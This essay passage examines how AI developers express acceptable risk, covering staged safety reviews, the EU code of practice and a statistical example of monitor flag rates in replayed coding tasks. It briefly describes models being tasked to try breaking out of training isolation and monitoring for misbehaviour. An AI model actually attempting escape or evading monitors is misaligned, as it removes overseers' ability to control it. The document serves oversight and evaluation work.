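OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that safety cases were among the company's new processes by November. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. At each stage, OpenAI evaluates whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. During training, OpenAI relies most on isolation and monitoring, and it now considers it responsible to train its most advanced models without live internet access. It tests the isolation by having teams of its strongest models continually try to break out. However, "sufficient" is a judgement, not a failure rate, so an outsider can't tell how much risk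 OpenAI would accept.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 also states its conclusion in words, rating the risk from misalignment as "low". One reader might take this to mean a 1 in 100 chance, and another a 1 in a million chance. A year without a disaster would be compatible with both readings, and so would a single serious incident. The word may be an honest choice given how little anyone knows, but no later observation could clearly show that it was wrong.

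Developers can use the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it must define measurable levels of risk for their most advanced models, explain which levels they would accept and why, and allow a safety margin. They must not go ahead with a model whose risks they find unacceptable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's assessment of these "systemic" risks. Companies choose the levels themselves but must describe them at least in terms of what a model can do, and the code sets no maximum probability of harm. A regulator could check whether a model has reached a defined level of ability, but that wouldn't show how likely the model is to cause harm.

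For common kinds of misbehaviour, developers could set numerical limits and test them. GPT-6 Astra received 34 serious flags in 54,218 replayed coding tasks, which gives a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval of about 0.04% to 0.09% for the flag rate. Astra would therefore have met a limit of one serious flag in 1,000 tasks (0.1%), provided that the replayed tasks were independent and represented real work, and that the monitor was reliable. An outside auditor could repeat such a test on fresh tasks after every update.

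For a disaster that must not happen even once, a company could state that the chance is below one in a million per year, but neither tests nor a few years of safe operation could confirm it. The number would summarise expert judgement, so a regulator could examine only the reasoning behind it. Stating it would still have some value, because outsiders could see how much risk the company considers acceptable and ask what evidence would change its mind.
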